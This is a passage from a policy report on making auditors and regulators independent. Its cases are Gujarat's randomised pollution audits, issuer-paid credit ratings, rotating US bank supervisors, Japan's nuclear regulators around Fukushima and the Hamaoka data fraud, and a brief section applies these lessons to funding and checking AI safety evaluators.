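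The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Emissions could fall without more plants complying. For example, biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, averaged 191 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, where the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would be a real improvement but would leave the average plant far above the limit.

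The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and they had the most to lose from an accurate report. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even if its auditor reported truthfully.

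Unsurprisingly, auditors are more honest when their clients can't fire them. The fall in emissions was less predictable because it also required a regulator willing to act on the reports and factories able to pollute less. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these numbers far from definitive.

### Which part did the work

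The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. Plants could still choose lenient auditors if payment were central but assignment weren't random, and they could bribe randomly assigned auditors if no one repeated the measurements.

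Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor who cared only about money could have kept the extra fee and gone on inventing readings.

The evidence for two of the other parts is weaker and comes from comparisons that were not randomised. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a surprise re-measurement at a plant under the old rules also seemed to report more accurately at such plants.

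Random assignment and central payment made the auditors less dependent on the factories, but only the re-measurement resembled overseers checking each other. Even the colleges that did it had little rivalry with the auditors. They audited a different class of plant, so they could not take business from the auditors whose work they checked, and the published accounts mention no reward for catching errors. Having little to gain from finding errors probably made the colleges fairer, but it also gave them no particular reason to check thoroughly. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might fade in the longer run if the colleges began to collude with the auditors, and the two-year experiment was too short to test this.

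The new rules also put no check on the Board, even though the High Court had ordered audits because the Board's inspections were failing. The farmers who brought the case had no part in the experiment.

### More inspections achieved less

In the parallel experiment, the researchers hired recently retired Board staff and roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. The inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports only a slight increase in compliance. The researchers suspected that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. When the Board chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In the researchers' simulations, inspections targeted by the Board reduced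 pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

Random selection had different effects in the two experiments. Assigning auditors at random kept plants from choosing their own, but picking plants at random for extra inspections made no use of what the inspectors already knew. Some random inspections are probably still worth having, because an inspector who chooses which plants to visit can avoid a friend's factory. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

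### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-measurement in 2012, but the court that had created the audits also had to agree, and did so only in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the Board's officials can choose who audits a plant. J-PAL says factories pay a fixed cost for the audit, but according to a grant summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, Gujarat introduced central payment. Both could be true if the factories pay into a common pool.

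When 3ie reviewed the reform in 2019, Gujarat had adopted the parts that separated auditors from factories but had not introduced on-site re-measurement to check the auditors' work. The Board's officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said the Board had taken up only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie thought a lack of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors, might explain the delay. The experiment tested the whole package, so its results don't show whether the partial version works.

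Pollution boards in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but changed nothing. In August 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental auditing. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates, says the rules include random assignment of auditors. It also says that one agency will certify, register, train and oversee the auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, warns that gaps in transparency and the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

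### Where there is no second reading

Pollution readings are unusually easy to check because a second person can measure at the same pipe with the same method and compare the results. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but these daily differences average out over many readings. Few other auditors face a test like this. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier study, in any field, with an independent measure of auditors' accuracy at the time they reported.

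A judgement that an AI system is safe enough to release can't be checked against a physical reading, as a pollution report can. If two evaluators disagree, that doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the first were paid to match the second, each would learn to guess what the other was likely to say, and they would tend to miss the same problems.

Random re-measurement could still work for narrower claims, such as a model's score on a fixed test or the date the company ran the test.

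Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the study's first year, and they offered to audit more plants than the new scheme had. Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields such as finance, where they need time to learn a client's business. An evaluator who has to learn a company's internal systems would probably also need a longer assignment, which would give them more time to grow friendly with the staff.

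Somebody also has to hold the money and assign auditors at random. In the experiment, economists with no stake in the factories did both. A pool for AI evaluators would need a manager too. If AI companies could replace that manager or stop paying into the pool, they would regain much of the influence it was meant to remove.

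## Credit raters with one paymaster and bank supervisors with two

In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately once factories could no longer choose and pay them. To improve credit ratings, policymakers have often encouraged more agencies to compete but left borrowers paying for their own ratings. American bank supervision comes closer to separate funding, because many banks have two supervisors, one state and one federal, who get their money from different sources.

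### How borrowers pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The grades run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers have had to hold mainly or only bonds in this range. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the market.

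Investors once paid for credit ratings but now read them for free. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that the rating agencies switched to charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, in the early 1970s. The change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it hard to stop subscribers from passing ratings on.

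In 2008, S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the value of a bond issue, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a company borrowing $500 million would pay $212,500. If a better rating cut its interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, the company would save $500,000 a year. The company therefore wants a high rating more than an accurate one, and the agency wants the company to hire it again.

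The main restraint on the agency is its reputation, since a rating that investors don't trust is worth nothing to the issuer. But investors are slow to find out whether an agency deserves their trust, because companies often sell bonds that aren't due for ten or twenty years, and most of those companies never default.

### Shopping for a mortgage rating

An issuer that can ask several agencies for an opinion and publish only the best one can get a flattering rating even if every agency is honest. This is called rating shopping, and it gets easier as the number of agencies grows. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 30% chance of giving AAA to a borderline security. The issuer has a 30% chance of getting an AAA if it asks one agency, and a 65.7% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one if it asks all three. If investors insist on two AAA ratings, the chance is 9% with two agencies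 and 21.6% with three.

Mortgage securities were well suited to ratings shopping. In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers. The top layer was paid first, so agencies would rate it AAA even if many of the loans were risky. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies, see how much of the pool each would rate AAA, and hire the most generous. The agencies it turned down couldn't easily publish a rating, because they needed information about the loans that only the bank could provide.

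Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn say the industry's profit growth was concentrated in securities of this kind. In a 2007 memo, Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, warned that competition might penalise accurate ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades. McDaniel had an obvious interest in blaming competitors, but he was also describing his own company's customers.

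When house prices fell, the agencies had to downgrade thousands of mortgage securities they had rated AAA. Ratings shopping and the wish to please issuers probably explain only part of this. All the agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a common-cause failure that honest agencies could also have had.

### What happened as Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn studied ordinary corporate bonds, where the growth of a third agency, Fitch, gave them something close to an experiment. Fitch was founded in 1913 but remained small until new managers took over in 1989. It then expanded, partly by buying other agencies. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

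Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share of bond ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, road and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used about 1.1 million bond ratings from 1995 to 2006 to calculate Fitch's share in each industry and year. They then looked at how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed where Fitch's share rose.

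Those ratings rose by an average of 0.19 of a step for every 14-percentage-point (one standard deviation) increase in Fitch's share, as if about one company in five had moved up one step, for instance from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself and controlled for its finances, the effect shrank to about one company in nine. It was larger for heavily indebted companies, which had the most to gain from a better rating.

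Ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference between the interest rates that investors demanded on different bonds, and they were worse at separating companies that later defaulted from those that didn't:

| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | How much likelier companies below investment grade were to default within three years, compared with those above it |
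|---|---|
| 13% (low competition) | 7.7 times |
| 23% (median) | 4.7 times |
| 31% (high competition) | 2.2 times |

These ratios come from a simple model without controls, and the data contained fewer than 200 defaults. With controls for company finances, industry and year, the ratings still lost almost two-thirds of their predictive power between low and high competition. The result was only weakly significant in the most demanding version of the test.

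Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold to the American public whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't suppress a bad rating by refusing to pay for it. They could do this because companies publish their accounts. Becker and Milbourn also considered whether default was harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, but companies' accounts predicted default no worse there.

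They thought the most likely cause was that reputation had lost some of its value. An agency that inflates a rating wins business now but risks losing business later, when investors find out. If a third agency will take much of that later business anyway, the first two have less to lose by inflating ratings.

The finding is open to dispute. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined it and found that the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings depends on how one controls for differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn also mentioned research in which competition helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began to compete with the established rater, and competition among stock analysts also seems to have had good effects. Competition may have helped among analysts because large investors pay them indirectly, through the analysts' employers,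 or because analysts make short-term forecasts that investors can soon check.

The evidence suggests that adding raters with the same kind of paymaster can make ratings worse, but not that it always does. Competition helps if agencies win business by being accurate, but issuers don't reliably reward accuracy.

### Issuer payment after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, created an office in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine the rating agencies every year. It also required federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that fewer investors would have to rely on the ratings.

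The Senate approved a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign a rating agency to each new mortgage security or similar product, so that the issuer would pay for the rating but couldn't choose the agency. Under the final law, the SEC had to study the idea first. It published its study in 2012 and has never set up such a board.

Another reform was meant to help rival agencies contradict the hired one. Under an SEC rule that took effect in 2010, a bank that hires an agency to rate one of these products has to make the same information available to other registered agencies, which can then publish a rating without the bank's consent. They have rarely done so, presumably because nobody pays them for the work.

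The European Union has gone further on the number of agencies. Since 2013, it has required issuers of such products to hire at least two if they want a rating, but the issuer still chooses and pays both.

Issuers still pay for most ratings, and the leading agencies still depend on their fees. In the American market for mortgage securities, smaller agencies such as DBRS Morningstar and Kroll have taken business from the big three. This gives issuers more raters to choose from, so they can still shop for favorable ratings.

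### Two supervisors who take turns

An American bank can get its charter (its licence to operate) from the federal government or a state. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one. The federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System. Otherwise it is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits.

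State and federal bank supervisors get their money from different sources. State supervisors charge banks fees that rise with a bank's size, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. Their motives also differ, since a state supervisor may worry about local jobs and lending, while the FDIC has to pay out when a bank fails.

It is hard to tell which kind of supervisor is tougher by comparing the banks they oversee, because banks can choose their supervisor. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the federal Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators began to look harder at its property appraisals and criticised some of its riskier loans. A regulator might look lenient because it was soft or because of the kind of bank it attracted.

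*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem. A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, let federal supervisors accept a state examination in place of their own, so that banks would not face both in the same year. Federal and state supervisors then took turns at most smaller state banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determined which came next, regardless of the bank's condition. If federal examiners gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did, over many banks and many turns, it could hardly be because they tended to arrive just as the banks got into trouble.

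Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 that covers the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. Agarwal and colleagues compared these ratings from 1996 to 2010 at banks that started with a 1 or a 2, because only those banks could take part in the rotation.

| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
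| Downgrades at banks overseen by the Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades at banks overseen by the FDIC | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues described federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The overall split of 62% to 38% is closer to 1.6 to 1, but the ratio exceeds two to one among the more serious downgrades. The gap was widest for the management rating, which leaves the most room for judgement.

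State examiners also tended to reverse federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points at the first federal examination, and the state examination that followed reversed about 0.05 of that. Under federal supervision, banks held a little more capital and reported more bad loans, but they did not lend less. The difference between examiners may be larger than the ratings show, because some banks seem to have tidied their books in the six months before a federal visit.

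### Why state examiners were softer

Local economic conditions had the largest effect on the gap between federal and state ratings, which was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher. State supervisors seem to have been lenient with banks when closures would have hurt most, which was also when the banks most needed supervision. States that spent more on training and had more experienced examiners were stricter.

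Fees may also make state examiners more lenient. They were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay them the most and could take their fees elsewhere by switching to a federal charter. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, so Agarwal and colleagues could not tell which of these explained the leniency.

The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation for the leniency. Examiners in the more lenient states were less likely to move into finance, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. An earlier draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The test isn't conclusive, because the researchers treated moves into finance as a sign of both examiners' quality and their temptations, and the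 two effects could partly cancel out.

### The cost of taking turns

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the federal bailout money they received during the financial crisis. A bank was also 40% more likely to get into severe difficulty later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had (by one standard deviation more than usual). Agarwal and colleagues suggested that leniency had delayed action, but they warned against treating these results as proof of cause and effect, because nothing like the rotation had determined which states had lenient supervisors.

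The study casts doubt on alternating between state and federal supervisors, and perhaps less on having two. Before the Riegle Act, state banks generally faced both supervisors every year. Once rotation began, they met the tougher one only every other year. Compared with similar banks that the change did not affect, they then received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, in its account of the study, described a conventional view that rotation is beneficial. That view is plausible because a state examiner knows the local economy and a federal examiner brings some distance.

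Under rotation, the two supervisors also had little chance to test each other's findings. The federal examiner arrived a year or more after the state examiner, and by then the bank itself might have changed. Neither supervisor published its ratings, so their disagreement became clear only when researchers obtained 15 years of confidential records.

### Silicon Valley Bank, where both were present

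Critics of double supervision complain instead that it blurs responsibility. Each supervisor may wait for the other to act, and a bank may play one against the other. For example, Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in 2008 while both the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC supervised it. A congressional investigation largely blamed delays caused by their inconsistent oversight. The Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees on the institutions it supervised, and the government merged it into another regulator in 2011.

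Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, is a more recent case. It was too large for the rotation, so the state's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it together. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. The next day, customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, within eight hours. The state closed the bank on March 10.

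*Testimony of Clothilde V. Hewlett* (Hewlett, 2023), given to the Senate by the head of the Californian department, says both supervisors raised concerns about the bank's access to cash from 2021 and about its exposure to rising interest rates from 2022. Federal examiners led the work on both subjects. The department's review, attached to the testimony, says the Federal Reserve had taken the lead in many supervisory activities, although the two supervisors sent most of their letters to the bank jointly. It concludes that the bank was slow to fix its problems and that the regulators did not do enough to make it act faster.

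The Federal Reserve (2023) reached much the same verdict when it reviewed itself. It put the blame first on the bank's managers and directors, but said that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew and had "failed to take forceful enough action".

Unclear responsibility may have contributed. California had the power to close the bank but left the central risks largely to federal examiners, and may have relied on them to push for a remedy. But the Federal Reserve criticised its own supervisors for failings that a sole supervisor could easily have had. The case also offers little evidence about rivalry, because the two supervisors divided the work and wrote to the bank together. If one had wanted faster action, a joint letter would have hidden the disagreement from the bank's directors, and confidentiality rules would have kept everyone else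 from learning of it.

Even the reviews came mostly from the organisations being reviewed. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision led its review, and California's department reviewed itself. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports* notes that when Signature Bank in New York failed two days later, the FDIC's chief risk officer led the review of the FDIC's supervision. The reviews were fairly candid, but each body had little reason to look for its own worst mistakes. California's legislature did call the state department to an oversight hearing on May 10, for which the Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance (2023) prepared a briefing on the failure.

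California's department promised to add another level of internal review to its examination reports and to work with federal regulators to get banks to fix problems sooner. Closer coordination may well make supervisors faster, but it gives neither the state nor the federal supervisors more reason to point out when the other is too slow.

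## Japan's two nuclear safety reviewers before Fukushima

Before 2011, two bodies reviewed the safety of Japan's nuclear reactors. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) examined each power company's application, and the Nuclear Safety Commission then checked NISA's examination. Unlike the two supervisors of an American bank, which get their money from different sources, both Japanese bodies depended on the budget of a national government that promoted nuclear power.

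On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all the electricity at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant at Fukushima Daiichi. Three reactors melted down because TEPCO could not cool them, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Neither reviewer had made TEPCO prepare for such a high tsunami or for a long loss of power.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. The ten members answered to the Diet, not to the ministries or the power companies. The commission could demand documents, and it interviewed 1,167 people. Its report, published in English as *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

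### A second review that relied on the first

NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Its officials could expect to move later to other ministry offices, including those that supported the industry. The Nuclear Safety Commission was in the Cabinet Office. The prime minister appointed its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and a secretariat of civil servants did the daily work. Until 2001, that secretariat belonged to the Science and Technology Agency, which ran much of the government's own nuclear research. No power company could cut either reviewer's budget, but the same government funded both.

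The Commission could not grant or refuse a licence. It wrote guidelines for judging reactors, NISA applied them, and the Commission then used the same guidelines to check NISA's work. The government inquiry into the accident described the guidelines' role in a chapter of its interim report, *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*. The Commission could catch NISA misapplying a guideline, but it was badly placed to notice errors in the guidelines because it had written them. Any gap in the guidelines would lead both reviews to miss the same danger, which is known as a common-cause failure.

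The Commission also had to rely on NISA for much of its information. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the American regulator required every US nuclear plant to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not share them. The Diet commission thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them.

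The Commission did sometimes question NISA. A blackout at a Taiwanese plant in 2001 had shown that damaged switchboards can cut off a reactor's power even if its generators and outside lines still work. When a commissioner raised the subject, a NISA official replied that, of the two common reactor types, one could last at least eight hours without power and the other about five, and that Japanese grid failures usually lasted about 30 minutes. The discussion ended there. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami flooded the switchboards as well as most of the generators.

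In 2006, the Commission revised its earthquake guidelines, and NISA told the power companies to reassess their plants. TEPCO's deadline was June 2009, but it privately moved the date to January 2016, and by March 2011 it had done no reinforcement work on Units 1 to 3. NISA knew the work was late and did not act. The Commission could tighten its guidelines, but it depended on NISA to make the companies comply.

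### The operators write the reasons

Under a 1990 guideline, designers did not need to consider blackouts lasting 30 minutes or longer. According to the Japan Times editorial *Nuclear power plant collusion* (2012), by 1991 other countries were requiring plants to prepare for long blackouts.

A working group of the Commission re-examined the rule. A forum thread, *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*, contains an unofficial translation of what appears to be the group's report. If the translation is right, the group knew of a 36-minute blackout abroad and of American studies in which blackouts contributed heavily to the risk of core damage at some plants.

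In October 1992, the Commission's secretariat asked the power companies to "write a composition" on why Japan need not plan for blackouts longer than 30 minutes. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) describes the replies. TEPCO wrote that its emergency power was reliable and that properly run plants would be safe enough. Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low. TEPCO's text went into the working group's report, and the rule did not change. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Commission when the document came to light in 2012, apologised and said that the companies should have had no part in the drafting.

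The English summary of the Diet commission's report says NISA made this request, but NISA did not exist until 2001. The full Japanese text, the National Diet of Japan's *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, names the Nuclear Safety Commission instead. It adds that from 1993 the Commission held that blackouts were unlikely, plants could withstand them well enough, and nobody needed to consider long ones. According to the English summary, the Diet commission obtained the evidence only by using its legal power to demand documents, after several requests for it had failed.

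The secretariat had asked for reasons to support a conclusion rather than evidence about whether it was right. The companies would have had to pay for any extra backup power, so they had a reason not to volunteer doubts. For the next 18 years, anyone who reviewed a reactor under the guideline was relying on a justification that TEPCO had helped write.

### What TEPCO and NISA knew about tsunamis

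TEPCO began building Fukushima Daiichi in 1967, using the seismology of the time. Later estimates of the highest likely tsunami were much higher:

| | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the original design | 3.1 |
| Area of the seawater pumps | 4 |
| Estimate of 2002, by the civil engineers' method | 5.7 |
| Ground around Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| TEPCO's trial calculation of 2008 | up to 15.7 |
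| Flooding on March 11, 2011 | about 14 |

TEPCO raised some pump motors in response to the 2002 estimate, which used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The Diet commission found that the society had chosen the method through an unclear process in which the power companies were improperly involved, and that NISA had adopted it without checking whether it was valid.

Also in 2002, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeastern coast, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers used this warning in their 2008 calculation. Their managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the matter further and built no new defences in the meantime. NISA received the 15.7-metre figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

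NISA knew of the danger even without that figure. The Diet commission found that since 2006 both NISA and TEPCO had understood that a tsunami higher than the civil engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the reactor cores, and that one reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off a remedy but gave the company no specific instructions. It published nothing about its evaluations and kept no records of them, so seismologists and residents outside the process could not challenge them.

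It is less certain that a firmer regulator would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, because a seawall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami. The Diet commission thought the accident was preventable. Watertight doors or generators on higher ground might have helped even if a seawall had not. The ruling doesn't excuse NISA for never asking for a seawall or any other measure.

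### Money, careers and shared assumptions

The Diet commission called the relationship between NISA and the power companies "regulatory capture". The companies feared that new rules would force them to shut down existing reactors and would weaken their position in lawsuits by opponents of nuclear power. NISA, which had approved those reactors, feared the lawsuits too. The lawsuits gave the regulator and the companies a shared reason never to admit that an old standard had been too low, although lawsuits by residents are normally a useful outside check.

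NISA's place in a ministry that promoted nuclear power clearly made things worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Nuclear Safety Commission was outside that ministry and did little better. According to the Japanese text, the commission knew that Japan had only three of the five layers of protection that the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends, and it tolerated this. When it began to update its guidelines for nuclear emergencies in 2006, it worried that extra precautions would alarm residents who had heard for years that the plants were safe, and that their alarm might lead them to oppose a plan to burn plutonium fuel.

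Some of the failure came from assumptions that people at both bodies seem to have held sincerely. Plans for severe accidents covered operators' mistakes and other problems inside a plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. The official who cited 30-minute grid failures may well have believed that he had answered the question, but his figure applied only when nothing had damaged the grid and the backup generators at the same time.

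Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Diet commission, went further and blamed Japanese culture, including "our reluctance to question authority". He thought other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. Kitamura's *What is the Background of Fukushima Daiichi Accident?* also points to causes deep in Japanese society. This explanation is too broad, because Japanese researchers had given the warnings that TEPCO ignored, and another Japanese company, Tohoku Electric, had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above sea level, where it survived the same tsunami.

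The National Diet of Japan's *国会事故調 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 ダイジェスト版*, a short Japanese version of the findings, gives a more specific explanation. Ministries and large companies hired graduates straight from university, promoted them by seniority and employed them for life, so people got ahead by following precedent and protecting their organisation. A regulator with its own budget would have had the same problem if it had hired and promoted people this way.

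Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but separate funding would probably not have changed the 1990 guideline if its drafters honestly thought long blackouts too unlikely to matter. It might have changed the 1992 decision, since a reviewer with its own engineers would not have needed the companies to write its reasons. By 2006, the main problem with the tsunami estimates was that the people who knew of the danger did not want to publicise it. An overseer with access to the estimates and a reason to publish them could have made a large difference.

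### The case for one strong regulator

Many people concluded that Japan should have a single regulator rather than two with greater independence. Nuclear engineers and seismologists are scarce, and splitting them between two bodies may leave both with less expertise than the companies they review. Each body can also assume that the other has checked properly. NISA could point out that its reviews followed the Commission's guidelines, and the Commission could point out that enforcement was NISA's job. In an emergency, two sources of official advice can slow the response.

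The Diet commission largely agreed. It wanted the new regulator to be "consolidated", especially for decisions and communication in an emergency. But it also wanted other bodies to watch that regulator and the power companies:

- a permanent Diet committee, with its own expert advisers, to supervise the regulator;
- an agency appointed by the Diet, with the right to inspect power companies on site;
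- further independent commissions, made up largely of experts from outside government, for unresolved questions.

A single licensing body is compatible with structural adversarialism if outsiders can test its work. To do that, they need their own technical staff, which New Mexico's watchdog over a federal nuclear waste site had.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet passed the law creating a new regulator before its own commission reported in July 2012. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *第２７回原子力委員会定例会議議事録* (2012) records that officials were explaining the law by June 26. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both old bodies in September.

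The NRA is attached to the environment ministry, which doesn't promote nuclear power. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and by law they make their decisions independently. Its staff may not transfer to government offices that promote nuclear power. The Diet commission had wanted no exceptions to this "no-return rule", but the law allowed them in special cases for the first five years. In 2014, the NRA also absorbed a government organisation of nuclear safety specialists, which gave it more in-house expertise.

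The Nuclear Regulation Authority has been much tougher than NISA. In 2013 it introduced stricter standards that also apply to old reactors, and by the end of 2025 only 14 reactors had restarted. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. During that review, its staff noticed that the operator had rewritten descriptions of rock samples.

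The Nuclear Regulation Authority also checked the Diet commission's suggestion that the earthquake itself might have caused a small leak in Unit 1, which could have released tens of tons of coolant in ten hours. It calculated that a leak at the permitted limit would have released at most 2.3 tons in that time, too little to damage the core if other safety functions were working. This calculation doesn't affect the commission's evidence about the regulators, which came from documents and interviews.

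### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant stands on the coast southwest of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. In 2003, Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist who later served on the Diet commission, called it Japan's most dangerous nuclear power station, according to The Independent's *Japan’s ‘most dangerous’ nuclear power plant admits to manipulating earthquake safety data*. The plant's owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down at the government's request in 2011 and applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors.

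Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It told the NRA that it had calculated 20 possible earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to their average, but its employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others that made it look average. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the full set of calculations would average 1,300 gal (a unit of acceleration) and the company would prefer 1,200. Its employees pick a wave of 1,200, run the calculation many more times and keep 19 results scattered evenly around that figure. A reviewer who sees only those 20 waves will find that the chosen one is closest to their average.

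The NRA approved Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023, more than nine years after the first application. It learned of the problem only in February 2025, through a tip to Japan's whistleblower protection system. According to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026), the NRA's staff interviewed the whistleblower and questioned Chubu several times, and the company admitted the misconduct in December. The NRA suspended its review that month. The public learned of the misconduct in January 2026, almost a year after the tip.

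Chubu then appointed a panel of outside lawyers, which reported in September. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) says the panel found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. The panel could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived. It also found that employees had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned.

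The company submitted an improvement plan in November. Japanese media then reported that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, according to a Xinhua article of December 1, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026). The authorities expect to penalise Chubu before the end of the year, according to the same article.

The NRA acted on the tip, whereas NISA had failed to act on its own knowledge of the tsunami risk. But the NRA's independence from the industry had not helped it detect the problem with the data. In The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested that nobody else inside the company was checking such data because they are so specialised.

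A second reviewer like the old Nuclear Safety Commission would probably have missed the fraud too, because it would have reviewed the same 20 waves. To catch it, someone would have had to see every wave Chubu calculated or produce an independent set, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they took their own pollution readings.

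## Aviation: a separate investigator, a delegated regulator and confidential reporting

Both of Japan's nuclear reviewers had helped approve the reactors, so neither could call an old standard too low without criticising its own past work. American aviation assigns approval and accident investigation to separate agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the rules, certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes. Because the NTSB doesn't certify aircraft, it has no earlier approval of its own to defend when one crashes.

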